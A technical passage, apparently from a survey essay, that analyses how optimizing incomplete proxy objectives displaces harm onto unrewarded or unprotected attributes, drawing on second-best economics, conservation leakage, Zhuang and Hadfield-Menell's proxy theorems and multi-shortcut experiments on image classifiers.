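Wang and Huang then conclude that distortion must grow too, attributing its "monotonicity" in the unevaluated share to Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 shows only that there is some loss when developers evaluate part of the list, not that the loss grows as that part shrinks. The table is a counterexample, since the loss falls from 0.57 with 70% of the attributes unrewarded to 0.35 with 90% unrewarded. Under the same assumptions, the loss for the tools falls from 4.8% of the best possible value with ten tools to 2.4% with a hundred. The absolute loss does rise if the effort budget stays fixed, but it levels off, contrary to the claim that severity grows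 without bound.

The conclusion can still be right if the total reward weight stays the same however few attributes it covers. For example, if the weights must add up to 10 and are shared equally, a single rewarded attribute has a weight of 10, while five have a weight of 2 each.

| Rewarded attributes, *K* | Effort on each unrewarded attribute | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 5.55 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 7.95 |
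| 5 | 0.20 | 8.94 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 9.86 |
| 10 | none left | 10 |

Now both columns improve with every reward term after the first. If *k* is the rewarded share of the attributes, total value as a fraction of the best possible is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2\,(1-k)/k}},$$

which falls towards zero as coverage shrinks. The earlier argument about the price of effort doesn't apply here, because adding a reward term weakens the existing ones.

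Developers who add a reward term therefore need to know whether it leaves the weights on the other terms unchanged or reduces them. In the study of heating and cooling control described earlier, the three reward weights added up to 1, so increasing one meant reducing another. If a new term takes enough weight from attributes that the system was already overserving, the unrewarded attributes can benefit.

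Wang and Huang also consider the objection that a single reward model could judge a whole task without listing its attributes. They reply that one score gives only one dimension of feedback, so *K* would be 1. This doesn't fit their own model. The reward there is also a single number, a weighted sum of *K* attributes, and it draws effort towards all *K*. A single score can therefore cover many attributes, although its weights may be poor.

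They offer no experiments, but they suggest one that would test the claim. Researchers could give the same base model different numbers of tools and measure quality on attributes outside the evaluation.

### The theory of the second best

The rise and fall of the loss is an example of a problem economists have known about since the 1950s. Lipsey and Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1973, first published in 1956) examined what happens when an ideal outcome requires several conditions and at least one can't be met. Lipsey's *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017) summarizes the result by saying that the conditions for the ideal are not "piecemeal guides" when some of them can't be met. Satisfying one more condition may make things better or worse. Wiens's *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2019) stresses that the theorem is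 about constrained optimization in general, so it can also be used outside economics.

The original article includes an example about tariffs, which Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, retells. A small country makes one good, which it doesn't tax, and imports two others, which it taxes equally. With no other distortions, having no tariffs would be ideal. But if the government can't change the tariff on one import, abolishing the other tariff usually isn't the best response:

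- If people consume the second import together with the domestic good, its tariff should be higher than the fixed one.
- If it is a substitute for both other goods, its tariff should be lower than the fixed one but above zero.
- If people consume it together with the import whose tariff is fixed, the government should subsidize it.

In the reward example, all ten effective weights start at half their true size. This does no damage because only the ratios between the weights affect how the system divides its effort. The first added reward term raises one attribute's effective weight to its true weight but leaves the other nine at half, which upsets the ratios and lowers total value from 10 to 9.65. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe their results as variations on the theme of second best, and their reduced bonus for tested skills follows the same logic.

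A stronger form of the theorem doesn't apply here. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, explains that when one ideal trade-off is unattainable, all the others should usually change too, unless both the goal and the constraint are *separable*. Roughly, this means that each is a sum of independent terms, as both are in Wang and Huang's model. Developers who can't fix one neglected attribute should therefore still balance the others as usual. With nine attributes rewarded, the tenth gets 0.27 units of effort and the rest get 1.08 each, which is the best way to divide the remaining effort.

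Lipsey doubts that separability is common and says he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases in real economies. It may also be rare among a recommender's attributes. For example, how much users value diversity could depend on the quality of the posts, in which case neglecting either would change the best level of the other.

Designers don't have to solve the whole problem before they act. Lipsey denies that his theory implies otherwise, and he agrees, for instance, that governments should tax heavy polluters. He recommends leaving a policy alone only when policymakers have no idea which direction of change would help. If total value follows a curve that bends downwards, a small step in the wrong direction loses more than an equal step in the right direction gains, so a random change makes things worse on average. Designers can often do better than guess, because they can test a new reward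 term and measure at least some of the attributes that it leaves out.

### Weaker rewards, a smaller gap and shared effort

One response is to weaken the rewards. With three attributes rewarded in the ten-attribute example, reducing each reward weight from 1 to 0.5 raises effort on each unrewarded attribute from 0.53 to 0.73 and total value from 9.43 to 9.81. This is harder than it looks in Wang and Huang's model, where the system always uses its whole budget and rewards only redirect effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a reward also makes the worker try harder, so weakening it reduces total effort. A developer who reduces the reward for a useful skill may get less of that skill without getting more of anything else.

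Reducing λ, so that the system depends less on the reward and more on what people want, has a larger effect. With equal true weights, square-root returns and each rewarded attribute at its true weight, the loss peaks when the rewarded share of the attributes is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2-\lambda},$$

and the largest loss, as a fraction of the best possible value, is

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{1-\lambda}}{2-\lambda}.$$

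| Alignment gap, λ | Rewarded share at the peak | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.14% |

When a system is driven almost entirely by its reward, the first few added terms cause most of the damage, and adding more soon starts to help. A system with a small λ needs more terms before adding another helps, but the damage up to that point is very small.

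Wang and Huang claim that reducing λ always matters more when developers evaluate fewer attributes, but they support this with intuition rather than a proof. The example contradicts the claim when no attributes are rewarded, because the loss is then zero for any λ below 1 and reducing λ further doesn't change it.

Effort on a rewarded attribute may also benefit an unrewarded one. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning effort that improves both accuracy and coherence, and argue that such links reduce the distortion without removing it. But the system may respond by putting less direct effort into the unrewarded attribute.

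Suppose a fifth of all effort benefits the ten attributes equally, whatever the system aimed it at. Each attribute then gets the equivalent of 0.2 units from sharing. With nine attributes rewarded, the tenth would have received 0.27 units without sharing. The system now directs only enough effort at it to supply the missing 0.07, so the tenth attribute is no better off. If half of all effort is shared, each attribute gets 0.5 units from sharing. The system then directs none at the tenth attribute, which still ends up with almost twice what it would have received without sharing. In this version, shared effort protects a neglected attribute only when it provides more than the system would have supplied anyway.

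In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, complementary tasks are more favourable because effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, which gives the worker a reason to do more of it. For substitutes, they suggest that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest, and offer strong rewards only for the measurable work. A teacher of basic skills could then earn a bonus for test scores without taking time from higher-order thinking, which someone else would teach. Developers could try the same with two AI systems, but the systems would need separate effort budgets. Otherwise, the rewarded system could still take resources from the other.

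## Choosing which attribute to protect next

It doesn't matter which attribute designers protect next if all the attributes are alike, but if they differ, the choice can determine whether a constraint helps. In the example below, protecting one attribute halves total harm, while protecting another raises it by a quarter.

### The above-the-mean rule

Suppose again that the optimizer must obtain *R* units and never reaches a floor. Each unit it takes from attribute *i* does $v_i$ of harm to people, and taking $x_i$ costs the optimizer $c_i x_i^2/2$, for example in lost clicks. As in the rising-cost model, the next unit ends up costing the same everywhere, so $c_i x_i$ is equal for all of them. This gives

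$$x_i = R\,\frac{1/c_i}{\sum_j 1/c_j},$$

where the sum covers the unprotected attributes. Total harm is then

$$\sum_i v_i x_i = R\,\bar v, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i v_i/c_i}{\sum_i 1/c_i},$$

which is *R* times a weighted mean of the harm per unit. Since *R* is fixed, a constraint can change the total only by changing this mean, and removing a number from an average lowers the average only if the number was above it. Protecting an attribute therefore reduces total harm only if its *v* is above the mean for all the unprotected attributes, itself included. If attribute *k* was supplying a fraction $w_k$ of the requirement, protecting it changes total harm by

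$$R\,\frac{w_k}{1-w_k}\,(\bar v - v_k).$$

The table applies the rule to four attributes with *v* = 1, 2, 3 and 10, equal costs and a requirement of 12 units. The last column shows the results when harm is *v* times *x*² instead. The rule and the figures are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from published results.

| Protected attributes | Taken from each of the others | Total harm if *d* = *vx* | Total harm if *d* = *vx*² |
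|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 48 | 144 |
| *v* = 10 | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| *v* = 10 and 3 | 6 | 18 | 108 |
| *v* = 10, 3 and 2 | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| *v* = 1 only | 4 | 60 | 240 |

The mean changes after every constraint, so the order matters. At the start the mean is 4, and protecting the attribute with *v* = 3 raises total harm from 48 to 52. If designers first protect the attribute with *v* = 10, the mean falls to 2, and protecting the attribute with *v* = 3 then lowers total harm from 24 to 18. Designers who test each constraint separately might discard one that would have helped later.

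With squared harm, only the first constraint helps. Each further one pushes more of the burden onto attributes where the next unit does more harm than the last, and by the third the total is back to 144. For equal costs, a constraint on attribute *k* now reduces the total only if

$$v_k > \left(2 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\bar v,$$

so the attribute has to matter almost twice as much as the average. This threshold is 7 with all four attributes unprotected, 3.3 with three and 2.25 with two, and only the attribute with *v* = 10 exceeds it when its turn comes. If harm grows as the power *p* of the amount taken, the threshold approaches *p* times the mean as the number of attributes grows.

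Designers could do better still without a strict constraint. If they could make the optimizer weight damage to each attribute in proportion to its *v*, perhaps through a penalty, it would take 6.2 units from the least valuable attribute and 0.6 from the most valuable. Total squared harm would be about 74, compared with 96 under the best constraints that still let the optimizer meet its quota. Setting such a penalty would require more accurate values of *v* than deciding which attribute to protect first.

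### Harm per unit, and how much moves

An attribute's *v* measures how much harm the optimizer does for each unit it obtains, not how much people care about the attribute overall. If lowering well-being slightly frees a lot of screen space, well-being may have a low *v* even though users value it highly.

The choice also depends on how hard each attribute is for the optimizer to draw on. Suppose the attribute with *v* = 10 is three times as hard to draw on as the others. The optimizer takes only 1.2 units from it and 3.6 from each of the rest, so total harm starts at 33.6 and the mean is 2.8. Protecting this attribute then prevents 9.6 units of harm instead of 24. The attribute with *v* = 3, which was below the mean when all attributes were equally hard to draw on, is now just above it.

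The most valuable attribute isn't always the best one to protect first. If the attribute with *v* = 10 is five times as hard to draw on as those with *v* = 1 and 2, and the attribute with *v* = 3 is a third as hard as those two, total harm starts at 32.3. Protecting the attribute with *v* = 10 reduces it to 28.8, but protecting the one with *v* = 3 reduces it to 27.3, because the optimizer was taking fifteen times as much from that attribute as from the one with *v* = 10.

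The rule becomes less demanding when the optimizer makes up only part of its loss. With a displacement share of *s* and harm proportional to the amount taken, protecting attribute *k* reduces total harm when

$$v_k > s\,\bar v_{\text{others}},$$

where $\bar v_{\text{others}}$ is the average harm per unit in the places the displaced taking goes. When *s* is 1 this is the above-the-mean rule, and when *s* is 0 every constraint helps. In the equal-cost example, a share of 0.4 is low enough that protecting the attribute with *v* = 2 would reduce total harm, though protecting the one with *v* = 1 would still raise it.

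### The same choice in conservation

Conservationists face this choice when they decide which land to protect. Taking land out of production can shift farming or logging elsewhere, an effect called leakage. *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis finding that US government action to conserve old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest reduced the annual timber harvest there by about 2.1 billion board-feet but increased it by 1.7 billion elsewhere in North America. About 81% of the reduction was displaced, so the policy reduced total harm only if logging the protected forest did more than about 0.8 times as much damage per board-foot as logging elsewhere.

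Balmford and colleagues also compare two hypothetical projects that each restore 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to natural habitat, assuming that other producers replace all of the lost output. In Brazil, soy production moves mostly to less biodiverse countries, so the local gain probably exceeds the losses abroad. In the UK, imports replace the lost wheat, barley and oilseed rape, and the great majority come from more biodiverse countries. The losses abroad are likely to be substantially larger than the local gain, and 40% of them occur in Australia.

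The University of Cambridge's *Biodiversity leak* reports an exploratory estimate that returning typical UK cropland to nature may do five times as much damage to global biodiversity as the good it does local species. If losses abroad are proportional to the amount of crop production displaced, the project would break even when about 20% of the lost production moves abroad. The estimate is rough and comes from a deliberately simplified analysis, but it shows how a project can help local species and still reduce biodiversity overall.

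Conservation projects often miss this effect. In preliminary results from a survey of 100 managers of tropical projects, 37% hadn't heard of leakage, and fewer than half reported trying to reduce it. Balmford and colleagues suggest this is partly because projects count only what happens inside their own boundaries. A team that is responsible for content diversity and measures nothing else would likewise miss damage to other attributes.

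### Leaving an attribute unprotected on purpose

If the optimizer will take its 12 units anyway, designers may do better to choose where it takes them. For land, Balmford and colleagues similarly propose directing displaced production to places with high potential yields and little biodiversity, even if that means losing some habitat there. They point out that damage in a known place is easier to track than damage spread across a market. They also propose reducing demand, which corresponds to lowering *R* and doesn't require knowing the values.

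Leaving only the least valuable attribute unprotected makes sense when harm is proportional to the amount taken. If harm grows faster than the amount taken, leaving several low-value attributes unprotected is better. In the example with squared harm, total harm is 96 with three attributes unprotected and 144 with one.

Another approach is to protect everything first and then ask the user which constraints to lift. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two others require moving boxes that might hold something fragile, and a slower one goes around the boxes. Every route except the one over the carpet requires opening a door. The robot doesn't know which of these changes its user would mind, so it treats them all as forbidden until told otherwise.

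Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. It doesn't ask about a third box and another door because no best route would disturb them. If it can ask about only a few of the remaining features, it calculates how much worse each possible set of questions could do than the best alternative set, given the least favorable answers. It then asks the set of questions with the smallest worst-case shortfall. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, addresses how to ask as few questions as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

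This is a cautious way to choose what to leave unprotected, but the user can only answer yes or no, so the answers don't show how much change is acceptable. A user might accept a little dirt on the carpet but object strongly if the robot crossed it on every trip. The 2018 method also assumes that permission to change one feature is no evidence about whether the user would allow changes to the others.

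The choice with the lowest total harm can also be unfair. Neth notes that each attribute could be the well-being of a different person. If the four attributes in the table represent four groups of users, protecting the first three reduces total harm from 48 to 12 but raises the remaining group's harm from 3 to 12. That group may have a low *v* because it loses little from each unit taken, or because whoever set the values gave it little weight. Neth compares the choice to a negotiation over fixed resources, in which the best agreement wouldn't leave the unrepresented parties with nothing. Designers who accept this would need to limit the harm to any one group as well as apply the above-the-mean rule.

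### Choosing what goes in the objective

Some of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose depend on ranking attributes by sensitivity, the value gained from one more unit of budget. This is also the value lost when the optimizer frees one unit by lowering the attribute, so sensitivity plays the same role as *v* in the ranking above.

Under Theorem 3, designers should build the proxy from the *J* most sensitive attributes, for a fixed number *J*. The proxy is the true value function with every other attribute held at its current level. Near the starting state, any increase in this proxy is an increase in overall value. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* explains the choice by describing the omitted attributes as those "out of which we want to take" resources.

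The proof compares the value of a unit of budget before and after the optimizer moves it. The attributes chosen for the proxy all have strictly higher sensitivities than the omitted ones, so some number α lies between the two groups. Taking a unit from an omitted attribute therefore loses less than α, and adding it to a proxy attribute gains more than α. Sensitivities change as the state changes, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance moved, so the net gain exceeds it for small enough moves.

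In the recommender with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, the two low attributes are the most sensitive. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right proxy at the start, although the designers chose them because they were easier to measure. If the levels were reversed, the same proxy would reduce overall value from the first step.

The theorem assumes that the optimizer is *efficient*, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy. Formally, it can't end in a state if another feasible state scores at least as well, changes no attribute more, and changes at least one attribute less. The theorem also assumes that value is concave and the cost function is convex, so that trades get no better as they continue, and that both functions are smooth.

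Proposition 3 shows that without efficiency, an optimizer could raise ad revenue by a tiny amount while reducing diversity by a huge amount, and its score would still go up. However briefly people let it run, it could do enough damage to leave them worse off. The best outcome they can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately. The above-the-mean rule needs a similar assumption, because *R* doesn't limit an optimizer that does damage for no benefit.

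### Holding everything else constant

Proposition 2, the earlier result, covers an optimizer that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. With the same kind of proxy as in Theorem 3, the proxy's score equals overall value in every state the optimizer can reach. The proof is a single substitution, and one reviewer called the proposition more of a definition than a theorem. It doesn't need a ranking of sensitivities or an efficient optimizer, but it does need control over every omitted attribute, including any that nobody has identified.

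It also doesn't indicate the size of the gain. Holding the recommender's diversity and well-being at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units of budget. Revenue and engagement share the other 2, and their sum is highest at 1 each. The optimizer does no harm, but overall value stays at 16 when 20 is possible.

### Updating the objective as the state changes

Sensitivities change as the optimizer works, so the right proxy changes too. In Proposition 4, people review the state at regular intervals and rebuild the proxy from whichever *J* attributes are then most sensitive. If the optimizer can't leave the region where Theorem 3 applies before the next review, overall value rises in every interval in which the proxy improves. The optimizer must be efficient, have a limited speed, and not prevent people from changing its objective.

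The guarantee ends when the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes become equally sensitive, which can happen before overall value reaches its maximum. Suppose the recommender reduces only well-being and leaves diversity at 7. Revenue and engagement remain the two most sensitive attributes until they and well-being all reach about 4.1. Overall value is then about 19.4, and the sensitivities no longer determine which two of the three belong in the proxy.

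Proposition 5 combines regular updates with holding attributes constant. At each review, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer holds the rest constant. In the recommender, it might first trade diversity against revenue until both are at 5, which raises overall value from 16 to 18. It would then do the same with well-being and engagement and reach the maximum of 20. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process converges to the best feasible outcome. It can't settle while two attributes have different sensitivities, because trading between them would still add value. When all sensitivities are equal and the budget is full, no better outcome is possible because the value function is concave and the cost function is convex.

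This is the strongest of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees, but they say it combines the requirements of both earlier approaches, each of which would be hard to implement. A reviewer of their paper objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the true value function and the cost function. Designers who knew the true value function could use it as the objective.

Neth agrees, because any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some point, so designers would have to be able to measure all of them. He adds that the result depends on the compactness condition, which excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get.

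The objection is a little too strong if measuring everything is possible but takes a lot of resources. Neth suggests comparing the value given up to find and use the true value function with the value lost by optimizing the proxy. In the recommender, optimizing the proxy yields a value of about 14.1 and the best outcome is 20, so the designers should be willing to give up as much as about 5.9 points to find and use the true value function.

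Neth's own suggestion needs less information. People run the optimizer on the best proxy they have, stop it when overall value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to tell, because some effects take a long time to appear and a decline may have another cause. The method also doesn't guarantee an improvement, since value might fall from the start.

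### Attributes that rise and fall together

So far, taking from one attribute has left the others unchanged. Suppose instead that in the example with *v* = 1, 2, 3 and 10, each unit taken from the *v* = 3 attribute also lowers the *v* = 10 attribute by half a unit. With no protection, total harm rises from 48 to 63. Holding the *v* = 10 attribute at its starting level also protects the *v* = 3 attribute, because taking from that one would lower both. The optimizer then takes 6 units from each of the other two, and total harm falls to 18.

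The protection works in only one direction. If the designers protect the attribute with *v* = 3 instead, the optimizer can still take directly from the most valuable one, and total harm is 52. The recommender may have the same problem. If a repetitive feed makes users feel worse, holding well-being constant would also limit how far diversity could fall, but with only diversity held constant, the recommender could still reduce well-being in other ways, such as by showing a wide variety of upsetting posts. Diversity is easier to measure, so designers are more likely to end up with the weaker constraint.

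A link can also make protection more harmful. Suppose each unit taken from the attribute with *v* = 1 lowers the most valuable one by a tenth of a unit, and there are no other links. A strict constraint on the most valuable attribute then prevents the optimizer from taking anything from the *v* = 1 attribute, its least harmful source, so all 12 units come from the attributes with *v* = 2 and 3. The total harm is 30, compared with 24 without the link. Allowing the most valuable attribute to fall by 0.4 would reduce the total to about 28.

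These examples assume that the optimizer can't break the link. A correlation in past data is much weaker evidence of such a link, because two attributes may have moved together only while nothing was pushing them apart. Neth points out that the result about omitted attributes ending at their floors also applies to a proxy that people use only because it correlates with something they value. If the two compete for the same budget, the optimizer raises the proxy and drives the valued attribute to its floor, whatever their earlier correlation. Designers who count on diversity to protect well-being should therefore test whether the link holds under optimization.

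### Attributes missing from the list

Designers can ask people how much they value each attribute already listed. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to recover the weight each stakeholder gives to each attribute, rather than find one good policy. The weights can be reused when the options change, whereas a policy that is close to the best among one set of options may be far from the best among another. Reusable weights suit the above-the-mean rule because every new constraint changes the optimizer's options, and designers then have to recalculate the mean.

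The rule's main weakness is that it also needs values for attributes nobody has listed. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) calls it "practically impossible" to identify every harmful side effect at the design stage, because people use the same system in many different settings. The robot's questions about boxes and carpets don't solve this, because Zhang and colleagues assume the robot already has a complete list of features and knows how its actions affect them.

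Suppose the example has a fifth attribute with *v* = 20 that isn't on the designers' list. Costs are equal, the requirement is still 12 units, and harm is proportional to the amount taken. The designers protect the listed attributes from most to least valuable. These figures are again direct calculations.

| Listed attributes still unprotected | Harm to listed attributes | Harm to the unlisted attribute | Total harm |
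|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1, 2, 3 and 10 | 38.4 | 48 | 86.4 |
| *v* = 1, 2 and 3 | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| *v* = 1 and 2 | 12 | 80 | 92 |
| *v* = 1 | 6 | 120 | 126 |
| None | 0 | 240 | 240 |

The harm the designers can see falls at every step until it reaches zero, but total harm rises after the first constraint and ends at almost three times its starting value. The true mean is 7.2 at the start, not 4, and 6.5 after the first constraint. Every listed attribute still unprotected is then below that mean, so the designers should stop.

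They might still notice that something is wrong if they can measure the resource itself. At the start, the optimizer obtains 12 units, but the listed attributes lose only 9.6. By the end, the optimizer still obtains 12, but the listed attributes lose nothing. The discrepancy would show that the optimizer is taking from something unlisted, but they couldn't tell from it what that is or how much it matters.

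## Tests on image classifiers with several misleading cues

Image classifiers provide some of the most direct experimental evidence, because researchers can train the same network repeatedly and remove a different set of misleading cues each time. Removing one cue often makes the network worse on images where another cue misleads it. The best explanation so far doesn't involve a budget, although the effect resembles the displacement in the budget models.

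### What a shortcut is

Suppose a network learns to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Most training photos of waterbirds have water in the background, so the network can get nearly all of them right by looking only at the background. It then fails on a landbird photographed in front of water. The background here is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in training but not reliably in use.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates shortcuts that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from those created by how people collected the data, such as one photographer's signature appearing only on waterbird photos. Networks learn both kinds because training rewards correct labels however the network reaches them. A background may also be easier to learn than a bird's shape, and a large network can memorize the few training photos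 where the background is misleading.

### Results on UrbanCars and ImageNet

Most early work on removing shortcuts assumed that the data contained only one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers on data with several. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with an object added beside it. The network must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background might be an alley or a forest road, and the object might be a fire hydrant or a cow.

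In the training images, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The test images contain every combination equally often.

A network trained in the standard way reached 97.6% accuracy when Li and colleagues weighted the test results to reflect the training mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were.

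They then tried four methods that use labels for the misleading cues:

- DFR retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups of images with the highest error.
- DI trains a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue.
- SUBG discards images until all groups are the same size.

Every method narrowed all three gaps when it had labels for both cues, but when it had labels for only one, it widened the gap for the other by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.9. The next table gives the results with labels for the object only. Its accuracies are the published overall accuracy minus the published gaps.

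| Method | Accuracy when only the background is mismatched | Accuracy when both cues are mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.2% | 28.8% |
| DFR | 78.3% | 32.5% |
| GroupDRO | 64.3% | 40.8% |
| DI | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| SUBG | 32.9% | 30.7% |

Every method made the network worse on images with only a mismatched background, but better on images where both cues were mismatched. The SUBG result probably overstates the effect of removing the object cue, because balancing the groups leaves only about 800 of the 8,000 training images.

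Methods that guess the cue labels had a similar problem. One of them, JTT, trains a network briefly and then gives extra weight to the images that network got wrong. After one pass through the data, 82.6% of the standard network's predictions matched the background and 60.6% matched the object. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. With the network from the first pass, JTT widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3 points. With the network from the second, it narrowed the object gap to 5.3 points but widened the background gap from 15.3 to 23.3.

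Li and colleagues found a natural example in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos in which many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images reduced the accuracy of a common network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Altering textures during training reduced the network's dependence on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. This is weak evidence, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and the six-point difference amounts to three images. Li and colleagues suggest that altering textures left the watermark equally visible or made it more prominent, in which case the network may really have come to rely on it more.

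Their own remedy trains several final layers, each on images with one type of alteration, and a further classifier that sets each layer's weight. It reduced the three gaps on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method requires knowing in advance which types of shortcut are present.

They left a theoretical explanation for future work. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes another method for reducing several shortcuts at once, still describes the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

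### An additive rule

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the pattern with a linear model. Each image has a *core* feature, such as the car itself, and several shortcuts. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the sum determines the predicted label. *Covering* a shortcut means randomizing it in every training image, for example by choosing the background with a coin toss, so that it no longer helps predict the label.

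If a feature agrees with the label with probability *p* in training, its strength is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A cue that agrees 95% of the time has a strength of 2.9, and one that agrees half the time has a strength of zero. In a second version of the model, which covers training data where the core and the uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label, a feature's strength is the square of its size in the input.

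A *group* is the set of images in which the same shortcuts are reversed, meaning that they point to the wrong label. Let *K* be the set of covered shortcuts, *U* the uncovered ones and *F* the reversed ones. With $s_c$ for the strength of the core and $s_j$ for the strength of shortcut *j*, the group's *margin* is

$$M_K(F) = s_c + \sum_{j \in U} t_j\, s_j.$$

Here $t_j$ is 1 if shortcut *j* points to the right label in that group and −1 if it is in *F*, so each uncovered shortcut either adds its strength to the margin or subtracts it. If the core is intact, the classifier classifies the group correctly exactly when the margin is above zero.

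The proof of the first version relies on the shortcuts being independent once the label is known. The log-odds of the label are then the sum of the features' strengths, each with a plus or minus sign. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these odds. Covering a shortcut changes its term to ln 1, which is zero, and leaves the other terms unchanged.

Suppose the core has strength 1 and the two shortcuts have strengths 2 and 1.5. In the first version, the core then agrees with the label about 73% of the time, and the shortcuts about 88% and 82%. The formula gives the margins below.

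| Covered | Neither reversed | First reversed | Second reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| First only | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second only | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With nothing covered and the second shortcut reversed, the margin is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the classifier is right. Covering the first shortcut removes the 2, which leaves a margin of −0.5, so the classifier is wrong. The lowest margin across the four groups improves from −2.5 to −0.5, but the classifier now gets two groups wrong instead of one.

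### When a group gets worse

The lowest margin belongs to the images in which every uncovered shortcut is reversed, and it equals

$$s_c - \sum_{j \in U} s_j.$$

Covering another shortcut removes a positive number from the sum, so the lowest margin always rises. Accuracy in the model never falls as the margin rises, so worst-group accuracy can't fall either. But it may not improve right away. In the example, it stays at zero until both shortcuts are covered.

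An individual group has no such guarantee. If shortcut *j* is uncovered and points to the right label in that group, covering it lowers the group's margin by $s_j$. The group therefore goes from right to wrong exactly when

$$0 < M_K(F) \le s_j.$$

In the example, the group with the second shortcut reversed has a margin of 1.5. The first shortcut has a strength of 2, which is more than that margin, so the classifier misclassifies the group when the first shortcut is covered. Similarly, the group with the first shortcut reversed has a margin of only 0.5, so the classifier misclassifies it when the second shortcut, which has a strength of 1.5, is covered.

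The classifier gets every group right once the core is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined, so covering every shortcut isn't always necessary. With a core strength of 1.6 instead of 1, covering only the first shortcut would be enough. Covering the strongest shortcuts first meets this condition with the fewest constraints.

When Alavi edited every training image in simulations of the linear model, 98.4% of the predicted failures occurred. When he edited only half, the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight and 35% of the predicted failures occurred.

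### Lost support instead of a shared budget

The second shortcut has a strength of 1.5 both before and after the first is covered, so the classifier doesn't come to rely on it more. The classifier misclassifies the group because the first shortcut, which happened to point to the right answer, no longer offsets the second. Alavi describes this as a loss of "accidental support". An optimizer that needs a fixed amount of a resource takes more from the other attributes when one is protected, but the linear classifier has no such loss to replace.

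In the second version of the model, covering a shortcut rescales all the remaining weights, including the core's, by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

A drop in performance after someone adds a constraint is therefore not enough to show displacement, because the constraint may have exposed a weakness that was already there. The two problems also have different remedies. Lowering a quota would not help the classifier, which needs a stronger core feature or more of its shortcuts covered.

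The UrbanCars results fit this explanation fairly well. If a method removes the object cue completely, the object should make no difference, so the two accuracies in the earlier table should meet somewhere between their starting values of 28.8% and 82.2%. With DI they meet at about 58%, and with SUBG they almost meet at about 32%. DFR and GroupDRO narrow the gap without closing it. These comparisons don't rule out some increase in reliance on the background as well, because the proof that this reliance doesn't grow applies only to the linear model.

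### All sixteen combinations on a trained network

Alavi tested the rule on ResNet-18, a small image network, trained to tell cats from dogs. He added four shortcuts to the images: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. He trained the network five times with each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts and tested every version on all 16 groups.

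With no shortcuts covered, the network was 99.2% accurate on images like those in training, but its worst-group accuracy was zero. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on training-like images to 73%, because the network could no longer use the shortcuts and was only moderately good at recognizing the animals themselves.

The worst group's margin rose in all 32 of the possible steps that add one shortcut to the covered set. Measuring each step in all 16 groups gives 512 cases. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average where the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the right answer and another, uncovered shortcut was reversed.

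One prediction failed. Covering another shortcut should not affect the accuracy of a group whose reversed shortcuts are all covered already, but these groups lost 8.5 points, mostly when Alavi covered the last shortcut. He attributes the loss to images in which the network misidentifies the animal and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting the mistake. The simple rule assumes that the core always points to the right label, but the network recognizes the animal only about 73% of the time.

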